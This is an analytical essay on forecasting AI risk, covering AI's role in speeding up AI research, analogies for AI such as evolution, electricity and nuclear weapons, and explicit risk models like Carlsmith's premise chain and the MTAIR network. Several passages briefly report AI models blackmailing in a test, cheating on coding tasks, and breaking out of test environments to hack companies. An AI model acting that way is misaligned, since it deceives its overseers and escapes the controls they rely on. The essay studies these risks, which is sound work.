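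The AI companies' own figures mostly show how much they use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the company's staff moving from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. These changes are large, but lines of code and spending don't measure discoveries, and the companies have an interest in how their products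 look.

The results were less dramatic when METR tested AI models on making actual improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimized version, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. If they are right, a burst of rapid progress could end when the easy improvements run out.

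None of this answers the original question of whether one project would outgrow the rest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying industry even if no single company is self-amplifying. In that case, Yudkowsky would be right that AI improvement can feed on itself, and Hanson would be right that improvements spread between projects. In the same model, self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification, so a year of rapid progress would not settle the matter either.

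The economists have used Hanson's kind of abstraction to study Yudkowsky's kind of process, and one of their assumptions brings back the old disagreement. To use historical data on human researchers, they assume that work by AI systems adds to progress in the same way. Yudkowsky objected to this step when he discussed Moore's Law, because the data come from human minds and the forecast is about something else. More direct measurements would reduce the need for the assumption, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the share of research budgets that the companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI's chart shows the dollars per researcher but not the total.

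## What do the common comparisons for AI show?

Evolution, electricity and nuclear weapons each have something important in common with AI, but each comparison supports a much narrower conclusion than people usually draw from it. Most such comparisons show that an outcome is possible without showing how likely it is.

### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups.

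| What the analogy describes | Examples |
|---|---|
| What AI is | a brain, an alien, a black box, a trick |
| How AI works | an evolutionary process, an agent, "autocomplete on steroids" |
| How people relate to it | a tool, an animal, a slave, a mirror to humanity |
| What people use it for | a companion, a judge, a weapon, the new electricity |
| What side effects it has | a pollutant, a driver of changing values, a source of catastrophe |

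Maas uses "analogy" loosely, and some of the 55 analogies, such as "software", are plain descriptions. Others, such as "tool" and "slave", contradict each other because only a slave has interests of its own.

He describes five stages at which a comparison can influence policy, starting with invention. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners condemned cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists there came to see computers as "tools to think with" rather than "thinking machines". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

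Comparisons also influence which scholars study a technology and which of its problems reach politicians. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines drew attention to the terrible injuries these weapons cause, but similar language has worked less well against "killer robots". Comparisons also affect which remedy politicians choose. If they think of AI as a product, they will tend to favour product-safety law, which doesn't deal with dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system.

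The last stage is legislation and the courts. People who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the images they were trained on. Some critics answered that the programs hold no copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A court could reach opposite verdicts depending on which comparison it accepted, so it would do better to find out what the programs store.

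It is less clear how much difference a metaphor makes. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime described as a "beast" recommended tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. But law enforcement was still the more popular answer in the "virus" group.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

People who worry about AI often compare it to an animal. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin about a comparison to raising a baby chimpanzee. The chimpanzee may be charming when young, but however well people raise it, it could tear off their faces as an adult.

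In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) asked why Cotra had compared AI to a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been an equally valid comparison. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows how a mind could turn dangerous despite a kind upbringing, but he saw no reason to think it shows that AI plausibly will. A single example can show that an outcome is possible without showing how likely it is.

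Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy. It can explain a new concept, evoke a picture, or supply an example from a reference class to help establish a base rate. He objects to the first two only when people treat them as arguments. The third use is an argument, but he considers it weak until someone has looked for all the relevant examples, including those that don't support their conclusion.

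The rate of serious attacks by animals raised at home depends on how one counts the animals. If one counted every animal people have ever raised, attacks would be very rare, because nearly all of those animals were dogs, cats and other tame species. If one counted species instead, lions, bears and chimpanzees would matter much more. The rate among household animals is also low because people spent thousands of years breeding from the animals that behaved well and getting rid of the ones that didn't. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on the developers, and choosing between a chimpanzee and a dog as the comparison can't settle it.

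Chris Leong, who commented on Barnett's post, thought Cotra's chimpanzee example had a fair purpose. Many people assume that developers could make an AI moral by treating it like a well-brought-up child, and the example reminds them that appearances can deceive. He recommended always presenting a second plausible analogy alongside one's own and explaining where AI falls between them. Cotra and Wiblin had done something similar by discussing Google Maps, a tool whose designers decided what it should do. Cotra rejected that comparison because nobody writes the code that determines how a modern AI behaves. Barnett agreed with her about Google Maps, but complained that well-informed optimists don't use the comparison.

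David Manheim made the more basic objection that Barnett had asked for detailed arguments in place of analogies but had offered no detailed model. Barnett had written that AI systems would be "born directly into our society" to fill roles that people had shaped for them, and had called this a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, which suggests that moving in a straight line is better or simpler. He called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and thought that an open analogy at least lets people see the argument.

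Manheim is right about this forecast. Barnett called it a picture, not an argument, and the word "born" can make people think of children. But a metaphor in a word does less harm than one the conclusion depends on. The householder who expected her tank to rise by twice the rainfall was also extending a straight line, and her forecast of 20 cm would have been just as easy to prove wrong whatever she had called it.

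### Evolution and AI training

The most contested comparison is with evolution. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use it to argue that companies can't reliably give an AI the motives they want. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet people love ice cream and use contraception. This would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the motives of a powerful AI to be just as hard to predict, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

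Companies train AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each batch of examples, a program calculates how the error would change if each parameter were slightly different, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

change in a parameter = −(step size) × (slope of the error)

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that evolution follows much the same rule on average, given a handful of assumptions. Roughly,

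average change in a trait = (heritable variation) × (slope of fitness)

Training reduces error and natural selection increases fitness, but both depend only on outward results. If one animal feeds its young out of affection and another does so out of blind urge, and both leave the same number of descendants, selection can't favour either motive. In the same way, training can't distinguish a program that wants to be helpful from one that acts helpfully for some other reason, as long as their answers are the same.

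A good comparison should also predict something besides the conclusion in dispute. One participant in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* listed some candidate predictions. Developers can train a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, but it then usually performs worse overall. Similarly, bacteria that resist antibiotics lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotics are present. The parallel is good, but researchers already knew the AI result, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it from biology.

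Some people also use human evolution to predict a sudden leap in what AI can do. Evolution produced brains that learned far faster than genes could change, and human abilities then grew rapidly. They argue that training will likewise produce something that learns much faster than the training process itself. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human leap had a cause peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and each generation passes on only a slight change in its mix of genes. Humans gained enormously once they could hand down what they had learned. Gradient descent already keeps what a network has learned from one step to the next, so Pope argues that AI has no similar gain to make.

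Pope also denied that people's modern tastes are an example of a mind that behaved well in training and differently after release. A Stone Age hunter and a modern city dweller each learned from their own surroundings, so they are more like two copies of a program trained on different data than one trained copy moved to a new setting. This is a strong objection to one use of the comparison, but it doesn't affect the point about motives, because neither the hunter nor the city dweller set out to have as many descendants as possible.

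Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also rejected the point about motives in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and the essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They mainly argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent directly adjusts all the connections that produce a network's behaviour. They therefore think human learning is a closer parallel to training a network. For example, if a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict that the child will come to think so too.

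This example assumes a lot. The child has a human brain, with whatever drives make children care what adults think, while an AI has to get any such drives from its training. Also, people in cultures that condemned interest found ways to charge it under other names, so learning to disapprove of it did not always stop them from doing it.

The best reply from the book's side is in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of its online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that genomes and parameters differ but argue that the difference makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, which would take up about 750 megabytes. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up more than a thousand times as much space. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying helps, and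 it was simpler for natural selection to produce people who looked like good friends because they really cared about their friends. A model's parameters have room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so gradient descent need not arrive at the same simple solution. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model can learn to imitate a friend without becoming one, just as it can learn to predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

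The reply is ingenious, but it undermines part of the original argument. If people are kind because of limits on the size of the genome, and AI training has no such limits, then evolution and AI training differ in the respect that matters for kindness. The remaining claim is that gradient descent tends to produce the imitation of care without the care, a hypothesis researchers would have to test on trained models. The reply does weaken the rival comparison with human learning, though, because children learn with brains that the genome built.

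*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares AI training to selective breeding, which falls between the other two comparisons. Breeders choose the conditions in which animals live and the behaviour they want, much as companies choose the training data and the rewards. Natural selection has no breeder, and people can't choose what their own brains find rewarding. Dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, respond strongly to human faces, and in many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Breeding therefore gives a causal reason to take Barnett's golden retriever comparison seriously, which the chimpanzee comparison lacks. Even so, a superintelligent dog might not be safe. It might fill the world with happy dogs and replace humans with owners who loved dogs more. Training can also have side effects that breeders would not expect, since recent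 rewards can change a model's personality and values wildly, in ways rarely seen in people.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to some evidence from existing models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and an antisemitic chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person. A model that learned from human writing might well copy human vices, but a model with alien drives might copy them too. The behaviour is therefore probably about as likely under either theory, and gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

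They also disagree about whether developers could correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers must solve the problem while AI is still weak, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, and the engineers would get no second attempt. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. They dismiss the comparison of AI to dragons in the book's supplement because nobody knows whether it helps to raise a dragon slowly.

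They are right about the dragons, but Microsoft is not a much better comparison for AI, because it is made up of people, who mostly want what other people want. Gradual progress helps only if weaker systems have faults like those of stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that language models had become dramatically more controllable with each version. The reports of models that broke out of their test environments and hacked into companies came later. These reports don't show that any model wanted to harm people, but they make it harder to assume that control improves with every version.

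The comparison with evolution shows that a process can reward an outcome without producing a mind that wants that outcome, since this happened with humans. But one example can't show how often training will go wrong, so it doesn't justify calling success "vanishingly unlikely". Developers also have far more control over training than anyone had over evolution.

### Electricity and gradual change

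Sceptics tend to compare AI with electricity and the internet, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that the change will probably take decades, not that it will be unimportant, since electricity changed almost everything. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate steps, and the later steps go no faster than people and institutions can adapt.

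Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but for nearly forty years electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Many factory owners had just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A hospital that buys an AI program for diagnosing patients faces a similar delay, because it has to decide who checks the results, who is liable for mistakes and what the radiologists will do instead.

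The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing models so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do would be irrelevant.

The most important difference between AI and electricity is that AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and they might do part of the work of adoption too, such as connecting a new program to a company's old records. Electricity could not design a better generator or work out where to put the machines it powered. AI also reaches its users through the existing internet, whereas electricity needed new wires to every building.

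OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents jumped during 2026, which suggests that adoption can be faster than it was in the factories. But an AI company can adopt these tools unusually easily, because its staff build them, understand them and can rearrange their own work. Its speed is therefore a poor basis for predicting how quickly a hospital or a court will change.

Even if the comparison with electricity is right, it applies mainly to the economic question. Slow adoption is a reason to doubt that an invention will transform the economy within a year or two, but not a reason to think that people will keep control of AI. A dangerous system could do damage from the laboratory that built it before any other organization adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor have other arguments about control, but the history of factories adds no support to them.

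The history of electricity supports expecting a delay between AI doing a task in a test and doing it across the economy, wherever the work depends on other people's equipment, procedures or consent. The delay need not match electricity's forty years. Its length depends on how much of the reorganising AI can do itself, which we can't learn from the history of electric motors.

### Nuclear weapons and arms control

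Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared AI to nuclear weapons. Barnett quotes him as saying that we would all lose a nuclear war, and that the same is true of AI taking over. People who make this comparison often propose a treaty or an international agency.

Rivalry can drive the development of both nuclear weapons and AI, even though the technologies differ. Two countries may each build a nuclear weapon for fear that the other will get it first, even if both would be safer if neither had it. Governments and companies could race to build powerful AI for the same reason. But the bomb's power was clear after Hiroshima, while rivals may disagree about whether anyone could lose control of AI. If they do, they will also disagree about what they would gain from a treaty.

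Arms control has relied heavily on things that people can count. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of them. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union could also count each other's missile silos by satellite, which helped make the treaties of the 1970s possible.

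segyges, in *Against doom and pause AI*, a blog post that opposes a ban on AI, notes that AI has nothing really equivalent to uranium or smallpox samples, so physical controls would be less effective, or at least very different. This is the most serious weakness of the comparison. A trained model is a file, and a thief can copy it while the owner still has the original. If one country destroyed its copy in front of inspectors, they would have no way of knowing whether there was another.

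Advanced computer chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Training the largest models takes many thousands of them, in buildings that use huge amounts of electricity, so a government could probably detect the training of a new model more easily than it could track a stolen one. But unlike a limit on plutonium, a limit on chips would weaken as algorithms became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues used, after three years the same chips could train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as many.

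The choice of precedent can also limit which institutions people consider. The Institute for Law & AI points out that proposals for an AI agency modelled on the nuclear agency IAEA, the climate panel IPCC or the physics laboratory CERN each imply a comparison between AI and that body's subject. An agency like the IAEA would mainly look for violations, while one like CERN would do research that its members share. Someone who starts by comparing AI to nuclear weapons may never consider an agency like CERN.

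Like the Korean War, the nuclear precedent can support opposite lessons. It includes an arms race that produced tens of thousands of warheads, and treaties that limited them. An official who thinks of AI as a strategic weapon may conclude from this precedent that his country has to win the AI race, while a campaigner may conclude that no country should take part in one.

Nuclear arms treaties show that rivals who distrust each other can still agree to limits if each can check what the other is doing. Nobody has shown that rivals could check on AI well enough. That depends on chips, data centres and software, which we can't learn about from the history of the bomb.

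### When is "AI is different" a good answer?

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can answer any reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026), an essay on an online forum, argues that most arguments for catastrophe depend on this answer. If a sceptic says people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, the answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power. If the sceptic says humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, the answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. If the sceptic says a shortage of computing power will hold back self-improvement, the answer is that a smarter system would get round it.

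AgentMa calls this premise "self-sealing". Nobody has specified the future system in any detail, so people can claim it differs from any precedent in whatever way suits their argument, and no observation of present systems can count against the claim. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk as low as 1% or as high as 50%. It can't be the only reason, because Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction risk varied even more widely, although he relied on precedents throughout.

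AgentMa also argues that people are bad at explaining even the past. They have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery or how much the internet added to economic output, so their theories about a system without precedent should do worse. A commenter on the Substack version of *But AI is Different*, who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent, replied that this objection applies to both sides, because it also undermines confidence that AI is relevantly the same as slavery or past technologies. The commenter was right about that, but then concluded that such wide uncertainty calls for caution because the stakes are unequal. That conclusion also needs an estimate of the downsides of caution, which the commenter didn't give.

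Vivek S, another reader of AgentMa's essay, thought that past technologies were pretty good evidence about how AI will spread through the economy, but poor evidence about whether it will be able to do all human mental work. Electricity, television and telephones never did, but there was no clear mechanism by which they could have, and there is a much clearer one with AI.

People treat exceptions this way in other fields. A doctor who expects a patient poisoned with hemlock to survive on a ventilator can explain why the earlier deaths are a poor guide. If patients on ventilators died just as often as the others, she would have to admit she was wrong. If she said only that this patient was special, she would give no reason to expect a different outcome.

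Sceptics also need to give a mechanism for their comparisons. Someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did should be able to say what will slow it down, such as the time it takes to reorganise a hospital. They should also expect faster change where that obstacle is missing.

The claim that AI differs from electricity because it can help to build better AI passes this test, because it identifies the relation that has changed, and economists have started to measure it. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no self-improvement, which was too strong, since AI was already speeding up some of the work of building AI. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that this feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself. A higher estimate next year would be a reason to give the record of electricity less weight, and a lower one a reason to give it more. The claim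 that a superintelligence would get round any obstacle doesn't identify an obstacle or a way round it, so no measurement could make it more or less likely.

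## Can an AI catastrophe be put into an explicit model?

Researchers have built explicit models of parts of an AI catastrophe, but the most important probabilities in them are still expert guesses. A model can show which guesses a conclusion depends on and how much that conclusion would change if one of them were wrong.

### Cowen's challenge

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked the language model GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper on the risk from AGI. He wanted a formal model or calibration that led to the conclusion that the risk was high. His Marginal Revolution post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* summed up the long reply as "nothing, there is no such paper". He had also asked people who ought to know, and none of them could name one. On the podcast EconTalk he contrasted AI with COVID and climate change, where anyone can look at the models, dispute their assumptions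 and test them against data.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial exception, a fault tree that Barrett and Baum published in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards, separating events that must all happen from events that could each cause the disaster alone. Barrett and Baum's paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but they put no numbers on the branches, so it could not have shown Cowen that the risk was high.

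Cowen argued that if the risk really were 99%, 80% or even 30%, someone should be able to model the basic mechanics. This doesn't quite follow, because you can be sure that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. But that confidence comes from a long record of champions beating beginners, and superintelligence has no such record, so Cowen had good reason to ask for a mechanism that other people could check. He also granted that the lack of a paper modeling the risk didn't make the claims wrong.

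At least one person answered the challenge by building a small simulation, in which AI systems at first became better aligned with human aims, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeded people's ability to oversee them. The person who built it reported that Cowen thought it was cool but not actual evidence, and agreed with him.

Scott Alexander had already attacked a related argument of Cowen's in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, and that extinction by AI was one distant possibility among many. Alexander read this as claiming that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers who see a starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. They would have no model of its crew and no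 record of earlier visits, but that would not be reassuring. Nor could they put the danger at 1% by listing 99 other things the aliens might want, because there is no reason to think the items on the list are equally likely.

Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and he didn't derive that figure from a model either. He also suggested assigning a 50% probability to a statement one knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". But someone who knew just as little, and was told that bloxors are greeblic, fizzy or plain, would have as much reason to say a third. Ignorance doesn't justify calling the risk of extinction distant or giving it any particular high probability.

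### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists building the first atomic bomb faced a danger with no precedent. The bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might fuse more of them, until the reaction spread around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a report in August 1946, a year after the first test. Physicists had also studied the question before the test, but it is unclear how closely the report follows their reasoning.

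The report compares two rates. Fusing nuclei add energy to the hot air, while fast electrons lose energy as radiation when they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it, so the important quantity is

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain.

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

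Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that the nuclei reacted every time they touched, that each reaction released a large amount of energy, and that all of it stayed nearby to heat the air.

Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". But the margin was narrow at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the safety factor fell to about 1.6. If nitrogen had been twice as reactive as they assumed in their most pessimistic case, the factor would have been 0.8, and this part of the argument would have failed.

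They therefore also asked whether a bomb could make the air that hot. It would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, because in a smaller one the particles would escape before passing on their energy. This would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into heating the air, and they thought at most 1% of the energy would. The bomb in the first test contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger fireball, the escaping radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons it hit on the way out, cooling the air further.

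The report ends less confidently. It allows that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommends further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked instead what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found that seawater would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has. Even then, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb anyone has exploded was about 50 megatons.

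The calculation was the kind of explicit model Cowen later asked for. A critic who thought the physicists had underestimated how readily nitrogen reacts could put in a higher figure and see whether the conclusion still held. The physicists could do the calculation because they understood the main ways that hot air loses energy and could set an upper limit on the processes that feed the reaction. Nobody knows of a similar upper limit on how persuasive an AI system could be, or how well it could hide what it was doing.

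### When the model itself is wrong

A safety factor of 1.6 is not a probability. To turn such a calculation into a probability of disaster, one also has to consider whether the calculation is sound. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave the formula for this. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

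Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The chance that the model is flawed is one in a thousand, and if it is flawed, the risk is also one in a thousand. The two terms are then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = about 0.000001.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the model's own figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is flawed. A model that gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total unless it was also less likely to be flawed.

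In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They were expert physicists with earlier tests to learn from, but they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, and it added a great deal.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk if the model is wrong needs a separate estimate. For atmospheric ignition, weapons designers soon found it hard to start a large fusion reaction even when they tried, which was an independent reason to think this risk was small. For advanced AI, people disagree most about what to expect without any model.

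Correcting for the chance that a model is wrong matters less when the model's own figure is high. If a model gives a risk of 5%, but there is an even chance that it is wrong and the risk is 15%, the overall risk is 10%. That is double the model's figure, not a thousand times it. The correction can also lower an estimate. If the risk were only 1% when the model is wrong, the overall risk would be 3%.

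### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk from AI is a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith released in 2021. It concerns systems that are very capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith set out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

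| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
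| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gave only the new total, so readers could not tell which premise he had changed his mind about.

Fairly small changes would be enough. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by 10 points gives about 2%. Becoming certain that such systems will be possible by 2070, while changing nothing else, gives only 7.9%. The timing of AI progress, which has its own models, therefore matters less here than one might expect.

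Yudkowsky has argued that this way of estimating risk gives answers that are too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With an even chance at each stage, Trump's chance of winning came to about 2%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, which makes him more likely to survive the rest. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the total is 16%.

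Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional on the earlier premises, which answers part of the objection, but it is still hard to imagine such a condition fully. The fifth premise, for example, concerns a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have evidently failed to control AI so far, which makes another failure more likely, but the damage has also warned them of the danger, which could make one less likely.

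Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, which pulls the product down as the number of stages grows. He thinks they forget other routes to the same result, too. Carlsmith's chain covers only systems that seek power for themselves. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%.

A defender of the method can reply that if a catastrophe requires six things to happen, a person who estimates its probability in one step may overlook some of them. The bias also depends on which outcome one divides up. Suppose that safety requires developers to notice a fault, admit it, repair it and persuade their rivals to do the same. With a 70% chance at each step, the probability of safety is only 24%, which makes catastrophe look 76% likely. One useful check is to divide up both outcomes and see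 whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of the steps needs to be reconsidered.

### MTAIR and its network

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tried to include more than one route to catastrophe. Its team included David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, both discussed above as critics of how people argue about AI. In 2021 the team began publishing a network built in Analytica, a modelling program. Each node is a hypothesis or a point on which experts disagree. Each link shows how one node affects another, and the final nodes give the likelihood of various kinds of failure.

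The advantage of such software is that an input can be a distribution of expert opinion instead of one number. The program uses Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a value for each uncertain input, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times to produce a range of answers.

Averaging experts' estimates for each step and then multiplying can give a different result from averaging their totals. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. One expert gives each step a 10% chance, and another gives each 60%. Their average for each step is 35%, which makes the chance of both steps about 12%. But the experts' own totals are 1% and 36%, which average 18.5%. The results differ because the expert who is more pessimistic about one step is also more pessimistic about the other. A model that drew the two inputs separately would leave out this correlation. Reporting only the 12% would also hide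 the fact that one expert's total is 36 times the other's.

MTAIR also used analogies as inputs. One part of the network concerns how hard it would be to keep improving an AI that had reached roughly human level. It draws on human evolution, the brain, human culture, the history of AI and present machine learning. For each case, the team asked whether a claim about it is true and, separately, how much more probable the claim would be if improving AI were easy than if it were hard (a likelihood ratio).

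One of the claims is Yudkowsky's, that our ancestors' intelligence rose quickly under roughly constant evolutionary pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this would be true with a probability of 60% if improving intelligence is generally easy and 30% if it is hard. Someone who began with even odds and learned that the claim was true would raise the probability of "easy" from 50% to 67%. If the claim turned out to be false, the probability would fall to 36%. Someone who was 70% sure of the claim would end up at

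0.7 × 67% + 0.3 × 36% = about 58%.

The separation is useful because different people can answer the two questions. Biologists can investigate how fast intelligence evolved, but whether that is relevant to AI is a separate question. The team pointed out that language came very late in human evolution, while developers train AI systems on language from early on.

The network combines these claims with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies their likelihood ratios as though the claims were independent. Some of them probably aren't. For example, a uniform structure throughout the human cortex and a close link between its neuron count and intelligence may both show only that brains run on one simple method. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, treating them as independent raises a probability of 50% to 90%. If the second adds nothing once you know the first, the correct figure is 75%.

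Writing the nodes down also exposed unclear claims, such as the claim that machine learning shows that intelligence is easy to improve. A reader asked whether this meant today's methods or whatever methods eventually produce human-level AI. Someone who thinks today's methods are a dead end but expects one great insight would say no about the first and yes about the second. Both answers can fit with expecting very rapid progress. In ordinary debate, two people could argue about the claim for hours without noticing that they meant different things.

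This makes the network more convincing as a way to show where people disagree than as a source of a single figure. It needs even more judgements than Carlsmith's six, and many of them are about how relevant one thing is to another, which no experiment measures directly.

### How other industries model disasters

Nuclear engineers also had too few disasters to estimate the risk by counting them. A large American study of reactor safety in 1975 instead combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an event such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. In 1979 a series of equipment failures and human errors damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That kind of sequence was hard to predict with the older method of checking plants against a fixed list of accidents, but the new method was well suited to it.

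Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries use such methods.

| Industry | Fixed tests and standards | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand set accidents under pessimistic assumptions | Estimates of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ratings of each hazard by likelihood and severity |
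| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known weaknesses by severity | Simulations of expected financial loss |
| Finance | Banks must withstand a set recession or market crash | Estimates of how often losses will exceed a limit |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers must show with verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight | Rare, mainly for new technology |

They conclude that governments often require risk modelling and base their rules on international standards, and that all of these industries combine fixed tests with probabilities. They suggest that AI developers could model their systems' risks and have independent experts audit the results. Regulators would then compare the audited results with a limit set in advance.

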